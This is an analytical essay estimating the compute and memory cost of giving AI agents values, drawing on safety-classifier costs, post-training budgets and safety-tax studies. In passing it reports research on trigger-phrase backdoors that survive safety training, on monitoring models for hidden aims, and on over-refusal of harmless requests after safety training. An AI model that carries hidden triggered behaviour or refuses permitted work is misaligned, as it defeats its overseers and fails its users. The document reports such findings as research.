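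A different Stockfish experiment is closer to R's situation. NNUE is fast because it updates only the part of its calculation that a move affects. When the developers turned off this partial updating, the evaluation gave the same scores, but the program searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 points, with a margin of error of 9.5. R would lose roughly this much in chess if v = c and its values did nothing to help it win. It would then have an expected score of about 40% against the faster version, which is a serious handicap. However, checking would take much less computation than v = c if R used any of the three shortcuts.

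Stockfish's developers have tried screening too. In August 2020 they began using the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the faster handwritten evaluation otherwise. *Stockfish NNUE*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the gain at up to 10% in speed and 20 points. Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided, but the developers removed it in Stockfish 19 because it underperformed in some positions. A screen that saves computation can be useful for years, but its mistakes can outweigh those savings once the main evaluation improves.

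Drawing up a shortlist can also take a lot of computation. Stockfish normally looks for one best move and abandons the alternatives once it has established that they are worse. When the developers made it work out the two best moves properly, it lost 97 points, and with the five best moves it lost about 235. So if R searched like a chess program and needed five good plans to compare against its values, it might lose more by finding the five than by checking them. The parcel company avoids this problem because R works out each delivery plan separately and can rank them all without further searching.

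### What language models spend on checks

AI companies already pay to check what their models do, and some publish the cost. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers, separate programs that look for harmful content in conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and the latest adds about 1%. Most of the saving came from screening every exchange with a test that needs very little computation and passing only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes this arrangement in more detail.

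OpenAI's checks include a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a piece of content complies with it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computation in some launches. That percentage has a different base from Anthropic's. An addition of 23.7% to the original cost is 19.2% of the new total, while 16% of the total is an addition of 19%. In terms of the formula above:

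| Check | v as a share of c | Fall in n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's classifiers, first version | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| OpenAI's policy reasoning, highest reported | 19% | 16% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, latest version | About 1% | About 1% |

These percentages will change, since companies also add new checks. OpenAI monitors everything that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, does with tools for outside users, for signs that the model is pursuing aims of its own. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says only that this comes at "significant compute cost".

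All of these checks are separate from the agent's own goal. A company runs a classifier or monitor to check a model's behaviour, and it would have at least as much reason to do so for L as for R. If developers could verify that R held good values, they might need less monitoring. The 23.7% and 16% figures therefore don't measure the computation that R's values require, though both are useful evidence of how much computation it takes to apply a complicated rule to a very large number of cases.

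The first test in Anthropic's system comes closest to showing how much computation R's own checking might take. It reads activations that Claude already produces while handling a request. These contain information about whether the request is harmful, and extracting it takes almost no extra computation. An agent that used this information to choose its own actions would still need to work out hard cases, but it could probably recognise most of the easy ones with similarly little computation.

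OpenAI uses both a reasoning model that consults the written policy and older classifiers that are trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy. The classifiers take less computation to run, and OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model. As Millidge would predict, the classifiers must be retrained when the policy changes, while the reasoning model only needs the new text. OpenAI combines the two by using small classifiers to pick out the content that the reasoning model should examine.

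OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models to recall its safety policies and reason about them before answering, which it calls deliberative alignment. This checking happens inside the agent, and the computation it takes depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model spends on the policy. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about a request and then 50 about whether it should help, v is roughly 0.05c. The model may need no policy tokens for a request to fix a spreadsheet but hundreds for a question about a dangerous chemical.

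R could instead keep its whole code of values in its prompt and refer to it constantly. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, give a formula for the arithmetic in an ordinary transformer, which uses every parameter once for each token it writes and also compares that token with everything earlier in the text:

multiplications per token = parameters + 2 × layers × width × length of the earlier text

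R's 200 kilobytes come to about 50,000 tokens. If R had 128 layers and a width of 25,600, which would give a standard transformer about 10^12 parameters, keeping the code in view would add:

2 × 128 × 25,600 × 50,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10^11 multiplications per token

This is a third more arithmetic for every word R writes, even when it is fixing a spreadsheet. If R had learned the code in training, the same values would occupy about 800,000 parameters and add about as many multiplications, some 400,000 times fewer. Looking up only the relevant page, perhaps 1,000 tokens, would add about 0.7% to the arithmetic.

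Many current models use designs that need less computation than this, and the amount of arithmetic is a poor guide to the total resources a model uses. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are promoting their own chip, measured a small model on a current Nvidia processor and found that arithmetic accounted for less than 0.3% of the energy it used. But reading a code takes so much more computation than having learned it that R would still have a strong reason to learn its values in training and look up the text only for unusual cases.

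## The share of training compute spent on giving language models their values

If R learns its code of values in training, much of the computation those values require is done before R makes its first decision. This is the instilling cost, and a natural way to measure it is as a share of all training computation. Developers rarely publish that share, but some publish how much computation each stage of training took, and the Allen Institute for AI has released the training examples for one family of models. Together, these are enough for a rough estimate.

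### Where values enter training

Developers can influence a model's values during pretraining, the first stage of training, by removing some documents or writing new ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, mention an early experiment in which researchers removed text that made a language model likely to produce phrases on a list. Models trained on the remaining text wrote less harmful material but were slightly worse at predicting language. Filtering needs little computation. A filter with a thousandth as many parameters as the model, reading every token once, would use about a three-thousandth of the arithmetic needed for training.

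Most deliberate work on values happens in post-training. Ouyang and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps that are still common. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked different answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' preferences. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

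Developers can also write their principles in a constitution or specification and have a model judge answers against it, which replaces some of the human rankings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model grades answers to general questions using a separate scoring guide for each prompt. Character training uses the same techniques to give a model stable traits, such as candour or curiosity.

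### What developers have published

OpenAI reported InstructGPT's training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, and the reinforcement learning took 60:

60 ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

Training on the supervised examples took another 4.9 petaflop/s-days, which brings post-training to about 1.8% of the total. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a similar figure for the supervised step, but puts the step based on human comparisons at only about 0.2% of pretraining. OpenAI's figure is probably better, since OpenAI ran the training.

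Very little of this computation went into learning what the contractors preferred. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and the reward model had 6 billion parameters. If each of the 33,000 prompts came with 2,048 tokens of text, training it took:

6 × (6 × 10^9) × 33,000 × 2,048 ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 operations

This is less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining. Getting InstructGPT to act on those preferences took about 2,000 times as much.

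DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported an even smaller share for post-training two years later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one training processor.) Post-training was about 0.2% of the total, or $10,000 out of $5.576 million at the report's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. These figures leave out earlier research and trial runs.

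By the end of 2025, post-training had grown much larger. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, over fifty times the ratio for DeepSeek-V3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including about 9 days of post-training. They then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1, the equivalent of 4.6 more days on the whole cluster.

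| Year | Model | Total training compute | Post-training compute | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 3,705 petaflop/s-days | 65 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 1.1 times pretraining | More than 0.1 times pretraining | More than 9% |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 Think 32B | 56 cluster-days | 9 cluster-days | 16% |
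| 2025 | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 60.6 cluster-days | 13.6 cluster-days | 22% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The Olmo figures measure elapsed time, including crashes, tests and repeated runs with different settings, and post-training often used only part of the cluster. If we count only the GPUs that ran the supervised training and the first round of reinforcement learning, and assume that round also used 224 GPUs, Olmo 3's share falls from 16% to about 6%. Developers of the best-known closed models generally don't publish a breakdown like this, and their shares could well be higher.

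### What the extra post-training teaches

Most of the growth in post-training has gone into skills, so it doesn't count against R the way growth in values training would. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that open models had put too little computation into post-training to do well on hard tasks. DeepSeek therefore trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and several kinds of work with tools, and used them to produce training data for the final model. It also built more than 1,800 practice environments with 85,000 prompts. "Human alignment" shares one stage of reinforcement learning with reasoning and tool use, so the published budget doesn't show how much computation went into alignment.

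Other developers describe the same priorities. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant way to improve models in post-training. A verifiable reward is one that a program can check, such as whether a calculation is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions, then combined them into one model. For the next model, DeepSeek kept the training method and worked on producing more tasks and environments automatically, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). L would also need nearly all of this training to do the same jobs as R.

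Even "preference training" can have little to do with values. In this step, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo to prefer answers from a model with 32 billion parameters over answers from one about a fiftieth of its size. They wanted the contrast to improve Olmo's reasoning. An estimate that counted the whole step as instilling values would include a lot of training on mathematics.

### An estimate from Olmo 3

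Ettinger and colleagues list the sources of their training examples, so readers can count the ones that deal with values. The supervised stage for the 32-billion-parameter model used 2,253,916 examples. Of these, 86,224 (3.8%) were classed as safety, which mostly covers when to decline a request and how to handle users who try to get around the model's rules. Mathematics, science and programming accounted for 72%. In preference training, 11,881 of 200,000 prompts (5.9%) were about safety. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts and had no safety category. About half of those prompts were mathematics or programming, and a fifth were general chat.

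There is no category for honesty or character either. The closest is a set of 290 prompts about the model's identity. Ordinary conversation presumably teaches some honesty and character too, so a generous count would include all the general chat and feedback. Supervised training took about two days and reinforcement learning about five, which leaves roughly two days for preference training.

| Stage | Time | Safety prompts | Safety and general conversation |
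| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised examples | 2 days | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Preference training | About 2 days | 5.9% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 days | 0% | 20% |
| Time spent on values | | 0.2 days | 2.0 days |
| Share of all 56 days | | 0.35% | 3.6% |

The two counts differ by a factor of ten, and the lower one is probably closer to what R's values would add. Most general conversation teaches a model to be useful, and a company selling L would pay for that too. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so a developer with no interest in values would still have had good commercial reasons for that training.

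Both counts treat every prompt as taking the same amount of computation. In Olmo's reinforcement learning the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a worked solution to a hard problem is probably much longer than a refusal. This suggests that 0.35% is too high. But the lower count includes none of the reinforcement learning, and a smaller Olmo model's score on safety tests rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during that stage. Training on mathematics and chat can evidently change how safely a model behaves, though not all of it should count as training in values. Given these errors, a range of 0.1% to 5% seems reasonable for Olmo.

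With the longer training for Olmo 3.1, post-training rose from 16% to 22% of total training compute, while the safety prompts' share fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%, because all the additional training was reinforcement learning. A developer that used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and divided it as Olmo's developers did, would use about 1% of its total training compute on safety prompts, or 11% by the generous count.

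### Labour, testing and delay

Computation may be the smaller part of the bill. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, wrote instructions for them and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most comparisons came from a single contractor, because having several people judge each one would have cost too much. Suppose that each of the 46,000 prompts in the first two steps took a quarter of an hour of someone's time at $20 an hour (both invented figures). The labour would cost:

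46,000 × 0.25 × $20 = $230,000

This amount is 23 times the cost of the GPU time for DeepSeek-V3's post-training, and about 4% of the cost of its whole final training run. It excludes the researchers' salaries, which could easily be larger.

Developers can avoid much of this labour by using other models. Ettinger and colleagues reused safety prompts from an earlier project and had DeepSeek's R1 model write the answers. But Olmo's 56 days don't include the computation used to train R1 or to generate those answers. A developer without a suitable model to use would have to do more of this work itself.

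Testing also takes time. About 12 hours of Olmo's two days of supervised training were spent evaluating, merging and confirming versions of the model. L would need tests too, at least of whether it worked, so the only extra testing R needs is of its values.

A delayed release could cost far more than any of this. If a model earns money at a steady rate for six months before a newer one replaces it, a two-week delay for extra testing loses the developer about 8% of that income. The loss is an instilling cost if the developer needs the two weeks to find out whether R has learned its values. If the developer already knows that R works as intended and holds it back because selling it would do harm, the lost income is a restraint cost.

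### Paying once and paying every time

Once R has learned its values, its developer can copy the trained network as often as it likes without having to teach each copy. The café owner is much worse off because every new buyer has to learn the animal-welfare code from scratch.

Let C be the computation used to train R, and D the computation that all its copies use afterwards. If instilling values takes 0.35% of training, its share of everything R ever uses is:

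0.0035 × C ÷ (C + D)

If the copies use as much computation as training did, the share is 0.17%. If they use nine times as much, it falls to 0.035%. The share spent on checking doesn't shrink like this, because R runs the check with every decision. A check that adds 1% to the computation for each decision, as Anthropic's latest classifiers do, would use 0.09C when D is nine times C, about 26 times as much as instilling the values.

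Each new model needs its own post-training, and DeepSeek went from V3 to V4.1-Flash in less than two years, with several other models in between. Developers can reuse some of the work, such as Olmo's safety prompts and the training method for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but they have to repeat most of the computation because a new network has to learn from the examples again. R would also have to repeat the training if it built successors from scratch, or if its values drifted as it went on learning. L would need some of this training too, because its successors would have to pursue its one quantity, but it would have less to teach them.

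### Whether the training worked

A low share of training compute doesn't show that a model learned the values its developers wanted. OpenAI used 1.8% of the computation to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at following instructions but only somewhat better behaved. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for something toxic, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

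OpenAI's researchers did not claim to have given InstructGPT human values in general. They trained it on the preferences of a small group of contractors, who followed instructions the researchers had written and agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Olmo's safety training also left room for improvement. The smaller model's final score was 70.7, while a similar-sized model in Alibaba's Qwen series scored 82.9 on the same tests. Safety tests mostly cover harmful requests, which would take up only a few pages of R's code.

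Instilling values may take little compute even when the training works. If a model already represents honesty and kindness after pretraining, as the research on character traits suggests, post-training mainly has to make the model act on those representations. But doing this reliably in situations new to both the developers and the model could take far more compute than any of these accounts report. If it took a hundred times as much as Olmo's safety prompts did, values would take up about a quarter of all training compute. The published figures can't rule this out, because nobody has yet shown that a model has fully learned a code like R's.

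## Whether the cost shrinks as agents grow

R's code of values takes up less than a millionth of its memory, but the same code would take up a noticeable part of a much smaller agent's. The overhead argument is about agents that compete for a long time and presumably grow as they do, so it matters how the overhead in memory, running time and training changes with size. These are different resources, so each has to be worked out separately.

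### Memory, running time and training at three sizes

Let K be the number of bits the goal takes up, N the number of parameters and b the number of bits each parameter can hold. Then:

memory share = K ÷ (bN)

If K stays the same, making the agent a thousand times larger makes the share a thousand times smaller. R's code is 1.6 million bits long. At 2 bits per parameter, it would take up 0.08% of a model with 10^9 parameters.

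For running time, let e be the computation spent on checking divided by the computation spent on everything else:

run-time share = e ÷ (1 + e)

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. In the earlier example of 50 tokens about values for every 1,000 about the task, e is 0.05 and the share is 4.8%. A model a thousand times larger needs about a thousand times as much arithmetic for each token of either kind, so the share stays the same.

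For training, let V be the computation used to train the agent's values and C the total:

training share = V ÷ C

Suppose values training uses 100 million tokens (100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each), and developers follow the common rule of thumb of training on 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes the same amount of computation regardless of its content, so values training's share of the computation is 100 million divided by the total number of tokens.

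| | 10^9 parameters | 10^12 parameters (R) | 10^15 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory share, code fixed at 200 kilobytes | 0.08% | 0.00008% | 0.00000008% |
| Run-time share, e fixed at 0.05 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Training share, 100 million tokens about values | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0.0000005% |
| Training share, values training grows with the total | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.35% |

The last row uses the lower estimate for Olmo 3. The row above it is optimistic at the largest size, because 20 tokens for each of 10^15 parameters may be more text than developers can find. If they stopped at the 2 × 10^13 tokens that R needs, the share would fall no further than 0.0005%.

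The run-time share is therefore the one most likely to persist, although e could change in either direction. If R checks its values once per task, and its tasks grow from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, e falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. But e rises if the work of planning grows with the number of people a plan affects, while R checks fairness by comparing every pair of them. Going from 10 people to 1,000 multiplies the planning by 100 and the checking by 11,100, from 45 comparisons to 499,500. This raises e from 0.05 to about 5.6, and R then uses 85% of its computation to check fairness. R would presumably start comparing groups or samples long before that, but then it would be applying a rougher version of its values.

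### Whether a stronger agent needs a longer code

The memory shares in the table are correct only if K is fixed, and it may well not be. The café's animal-welfare code has no clause about egg white made by yeast in a tank, because nobody sold it when the owner wrote the code. Once a supplier offers it, the owner needs a new clause, or a principle general enough to cover it. A more capable agent will meet cases like this more often, and will create some of them itself.

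An agent's code may also need finer distinctions as the agent gets better at predicting the effects of its actions. An agent that can't predict how a delivery route will affect each household's sleep has no use for a rule about how much sleep a faster delivery is worth. Reflection could lengthen the code, as the agent thinks of exceptions to its rules, but it can also shorten the code. Someone who realises that separate rules against lying, forgery and false advertising all forbid deception can replace the three with one.

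Suppose K grows as a power of N, starting from K₀ bits in a model with N₀ parameters:

K = K₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^α

The memory share is then proportional to N^(α − 1), so it stays constant only if the code grows as fast as the agent (α = 1). The table below shows how R's code would change if R grew from 10^12 to 10^15 parameters.

| α | Size of the code at 10^15 parameters | Memory share |
| --- | --- | --- |
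| 0 | 200 kilobytes | 0.00000008% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 megabytes | 0.0000025% |
| 1 | 200 megabytes | 0.00008% |
| 1.5 | 6.3 gigabytes | 0.0025% |
| 2.37 | 2.5 terabytes | 1% |

If the model grows a thousandfold, the code has to grow from one short book to a thousand short books to keep its share of the model constant. To make up even 1% of the larger model, the code has to grow 12.5 million times.

α could be about 1. Suppose R stores a weight for every pair of its values. K then grows as the square of the number of values, so the share stays constant if a model a thousand times larger has about 32 times as many values. Or suppose the number of concepts R represents grows in proportion to N, and R values a fixed fraction of them. The number of pointers then grows in proportion to N, and each pointer also gets longer, from 20 bits for one of a million concepts to 30 bits for one of a billion, so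 the memory share rises by half.

The parts of a code may also grow at different rates, and then the fastest-growing part eventually takes up most of the space. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for the effort needed to keep an AI model's faults below a fixed level. Canale proves that if the total is a sum of such powers, a trend fitted to small models will underestimate the growth in large ones. The same would be true of K.

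A better world model has the opposite effect, because it gives R more concepts to point to. A larger model that already recognises bribes in all their forms needs only a pointer to the concept, while a small model needs a page of description. Having a thousand times as many concepts adds only 10 bits to each pointer. Carlsmith expects honesty to take up an even smaller share of a model's capacity in future models. If this effect is strong enough, α could even be negative.

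K probably grows more slowly than N, because much of what a larger model knows, such as the structure of proteins or old football results, needs no new clause in a code of values. This claim rests on a judgement about what models learn, not on a measurement of K.

### How much training larger models need

Canale measured something close to V, the training needed to correct a particular fault. The first data came from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same amount of text. Other researchers had turned Pythia models of eight sizes, from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, and had trained them to resist text designed to fool them. The computation needed to reduce the success rate of these attacks to 10% grew as N^0.60. Pretraining computation grew in proportion to N, so the computation needed for this resistance fell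 from about 0.3% of pretraining computation in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest. However, the smaller models were trained for more rounds, and the attacks they faced strengthened more slowly, which may have exaggerated the fall.

Canale then trained seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same method. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with the number of parameters, N (it scaled as N^−0.05). The computation needed to correct stated dispositions, such as seeking power or wealth, grew as N^0.48. If the trend for dispositions continued and the total computation budget grew in proportion to N, correcting them in a model a thousand times larger would take a share of the budget 36 times smaller.

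It might not continue, because the exponents rose with size, and at 72 billion parameters the estimates for both faults were close to 1, though very uncertain. The result for false answers also depends on the target. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When the target was instead to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

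For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs, the exponent was 0.83, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether it was below 1. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, yet the largest model didn't need more examples to correct it.

Canale also tested hidden faults by planting a behaviour that appeared only after a trigger phrase. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When it didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes tested. The computation needed to give a model good values could therefore depend more on whether developers know what is wrong with the model than on its size. Canale didn't count the work of finding faults, or test whether correcting them uses up capacity that a model could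 use for something else.

### Test scores before and after safety training

Researchers have looked for lost capacity indirectly, by testing whether alignment makes models worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt an alignment method that made models much worse at those tasks.

Early results suggested that the loss disappears as models get larger. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues gave language models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size, though formatting changes affected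 scores much more.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) changed the models' parameters as well. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after this training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it contained a few. Both studies came from Anthropic and used models of the same sizes, so they are not fully independent.

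*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) later found a similar trend. It reports that post-training widens the gap in uncertainty between models and writers. In three model families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, post-training widened the gap less in larger models, on at least one measure.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have shown much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning. The model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 56.3% after SafeChain and to 32.5% after DirectRefusal,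 which is below the 40.8% average of the ordinary model its developers had built s1.1-32B from. After DirectRefusal, it solved 4 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, down from 12.

DirectRefusal also cut the model's harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, while SafeChain cut them only to 30.8%. Two other reasoning models of the same size lost about 15 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, after DirectRefusal, but only 1 and 8 points after SafeChain. SafeChain's text came from a model related to the one that lost 1 point, and Huang and colleagues suspected that familiar text does less damage.

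*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having each model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before being trained on them. The two papers share an author, so this is not a fully independent replication. On the three tests given to both sizes of s1.1, DirectRefusal lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's performance by 46.6 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26.3. With rewritten examples, the drops were 9.2 and 8.8 points.

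*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety training methods on a different family of reasoning models. With STAR-1, an existing set of safety examples, the loss grew from 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.7 at 14 billion. The paper's own method, which trains safety and reasoning together, kept average scores close to where they started.

| Safety training | Smaller model | Larger model |
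| --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal, original wording | −46.6 points (7 billion parameters) | −26.3 points (32 billion) |
| DirectRefusal, in the model's own words | −9.2 points (7 billion) | −8.8 points (32 billion) |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 points (1.5 billion) | −4.7 points (14 billion) |
| Safety and reasoning trained together | +1.5 points (1.5 billion) | +0.5 points (14 billion) |

The two papers use different tests, so only changes along a row are comparable. The loss shrinks a lot in one row, grows in another and barely changes in the others. At 671 billion parameters, the largest size Sun and colleagues tried, their method lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 86.6% to 85.3%.

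Method and starting model seem to matter more than size. Xie and colleagues also used STAR-1, and their 7-billion-parameter model lost 17.1 points, while a model of the same size lost 4.0 in the other study. Different tests may explain some of the gap, but limited capacity seems unlikely to explain the rest, because the two models were the same size and trained on the same examples.

### What a lower score can mean

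A model may do worse after safety training because it has forgotten some of what it knew. Training on refusals alone changes parameters that the model also uses for mathematics, and the examples contain no mathematics to correct the damage. Bai and colleagues thought their larger models did well partly because large models forget less when they learn something new. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was merging models, for example by averaging the parameters from before and after training. The merged model has no more parameters than the original, so it doesn't need a larger network for any ability it recovers.

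Excessive refusal is another possibility, since a model gets no marks for refusing a harmless question. Xie and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on harmless requests that sound dangerous. It answered all of them before training, but only about half after training with DirectRefusal or STAR-1. Sun and colleagues reduced mistaken refusals from 48% to 22% by adding harmless requests to the training, although the average safety score also fell from 99% to 96%. If R refuses a harmless job, it loses the income because it misjudged the job, not because its values took up memory.

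Two kinds of training can also interfere with each other. Let s be the direction in which a small change to the parameters most improves safety, and r the direction that most improves reasoning. If the two partly oppose each other, so that s·r is negative, a step along s makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues replace s with:

s − (s·r ÷ |r|²) × r

The correction removes the part of s that opposes r and keeps the rest. For small enough steps, safety training then does no harm to reasoning. Without the correction, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on a mathematics test instead of 93.1%, so the correction accounts for only part of their success. Their models also practised mathematics and programming during the training, and may have ended level with the original models only because this practice made up for a loss.

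Of these explanations, only lack of capacity supports the overhead argument. If the model lacked capacity, it could not hold its values without giving up something else, and no change in the order, wording or amount of training could prevent the loss. Preventing forgetting and interference can add to the computation needed to instill the values, but neither problem shows that the values take up much capacity.

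The model's average score in *Safety Tax* fell by almost half, but a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. Even if the model memorised all 1,000 examples word for word, at 1,000 tokens each and 16 bits per token, it would need to store only 16 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill 8 million parameters, or 0.025% of the model.

Xie and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a model on 600 safety examples and varied only how many the model had first rewritten in its own words. Its accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. Training on just 10 examples also raised its average safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the set. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model what is harmful, so the model had probably learned that already and the examples taught it to act on it, as one would expect if values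 are mostly pointers to existing knowledge.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) argues that capacity does matter, specifically a model's width. It claims that a narrow model has to fit many abilities into few output channels, so improving one makes another worse. In five model families, scores that moved in opposite directions as the models grew rose and fell together when divided by width. But dividing two unrelated scores by the same number can also make them rise and fall together, especially when that number varies much more than the scores do. The result is therefore weak evidence that values compete with abilities for space.

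### An experiment that would isolate capacity

To test for lack of capacity, researchers would need models with no spare capacity. They could give each model more of the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments than it can hold, and count how many facts it learns. One version of each model would learn only the biographies, as L might, and another would also learn a code the size of R's.

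The experiment would work best with small models, where the difference should be largest. If the code takes up its full 1.6 million bits, the second version should learn 8% fewer facts at 10 million parameters, 0.8% fewer at 100 million and 0.08% fewer at a billion. An 8% difference would be easy to detect, but a 0.08% difference might be lost in the random variation between training runs.

Both versions would have to train on the biographies until their scores stopped improving, with the code mixed in throughout, so that forgetting couldn't explain the difference. Researchers could deal with excessive refusal by grading only questions that the code gives no reason to refuse. They could also borrow Canale's rule of comparing models only once they have reached the same safety level without refusing too many harmless requests. A third version could learn rules for an invented board game, equal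 in length to the code, to show whether values take up more room than other material.

A model with 10 million parameters can't understand a code like R's, so researchers would need a code for a simple artificial world, and the model would have to apply it to new cases instead of reciting it. They could then teach both versions of the model the concepts in the code before training one of them to act on it. If values are mostly pointers, nearly all of the 8% gap should disappear.

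## How large a cost must be before competition removes it

Estimates of R's overhead so far range from less than a millionth of its memory to about 5% of its running time, or more if R checks its values inefficiently. Whether L would eventually displace R depends on how quickly an overhead of a given size makes R fall behind, and on how long the competition lasts.

### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection: members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and the differences must affect how well members survive and reproduce. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), biologists generally accept these conditions, although some challenge their generality, mostly over the role of chance. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to AI. Agents could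 differ in their goals, world models and planning ability. They could resemble earlier agents because developers customise old versions, or because agents imitate or design one another. The more accurate and efficient agents would spread.

The overhead argument requires all of this to be true of goals in particular. Some agents must have lean goals and others rich ones, their successors must mostly keep those goals, and the goals themselves must cause the difference in growth. If L grows faster only because its owner has cheap electricity, its goal will spread along with L for a while, but the next cheap contract may go to R.

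Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them to different degrees. Selection weakens, for example, when developers copy improvements from one another, because a successful technique is no longer confined to one line of descent. Suppose L used its spare memory to find a better way of planning deliveries. R's developer might copy the method within months without copying L's goal, and the discovery would then stop giving L's goal an advantage.

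### The two-type equation

Let x be R's share of all resources, and let r_L and r_R be the rates at which L and R grow. The selection coefficient s is the difference between them, r_L − r_R. The replicator equation says that a type's share changes in proportion to the gap between its own growth rate and the population's average:

dx/dt = x × (r_R − average)

With two types, the average is x × r_R + (1 − x) × r_L, so:

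dx/dt = −s × x × (1 − x)

R's share falls fastest when the two types are equally common. The rule is simpler in terms of odds. If x is R's share, its odds are x ÷ (1 − x), and the logarithm of the odds falls by s in each unit of time:

ln(odds at time t) = ln(odds at the start) − s × t

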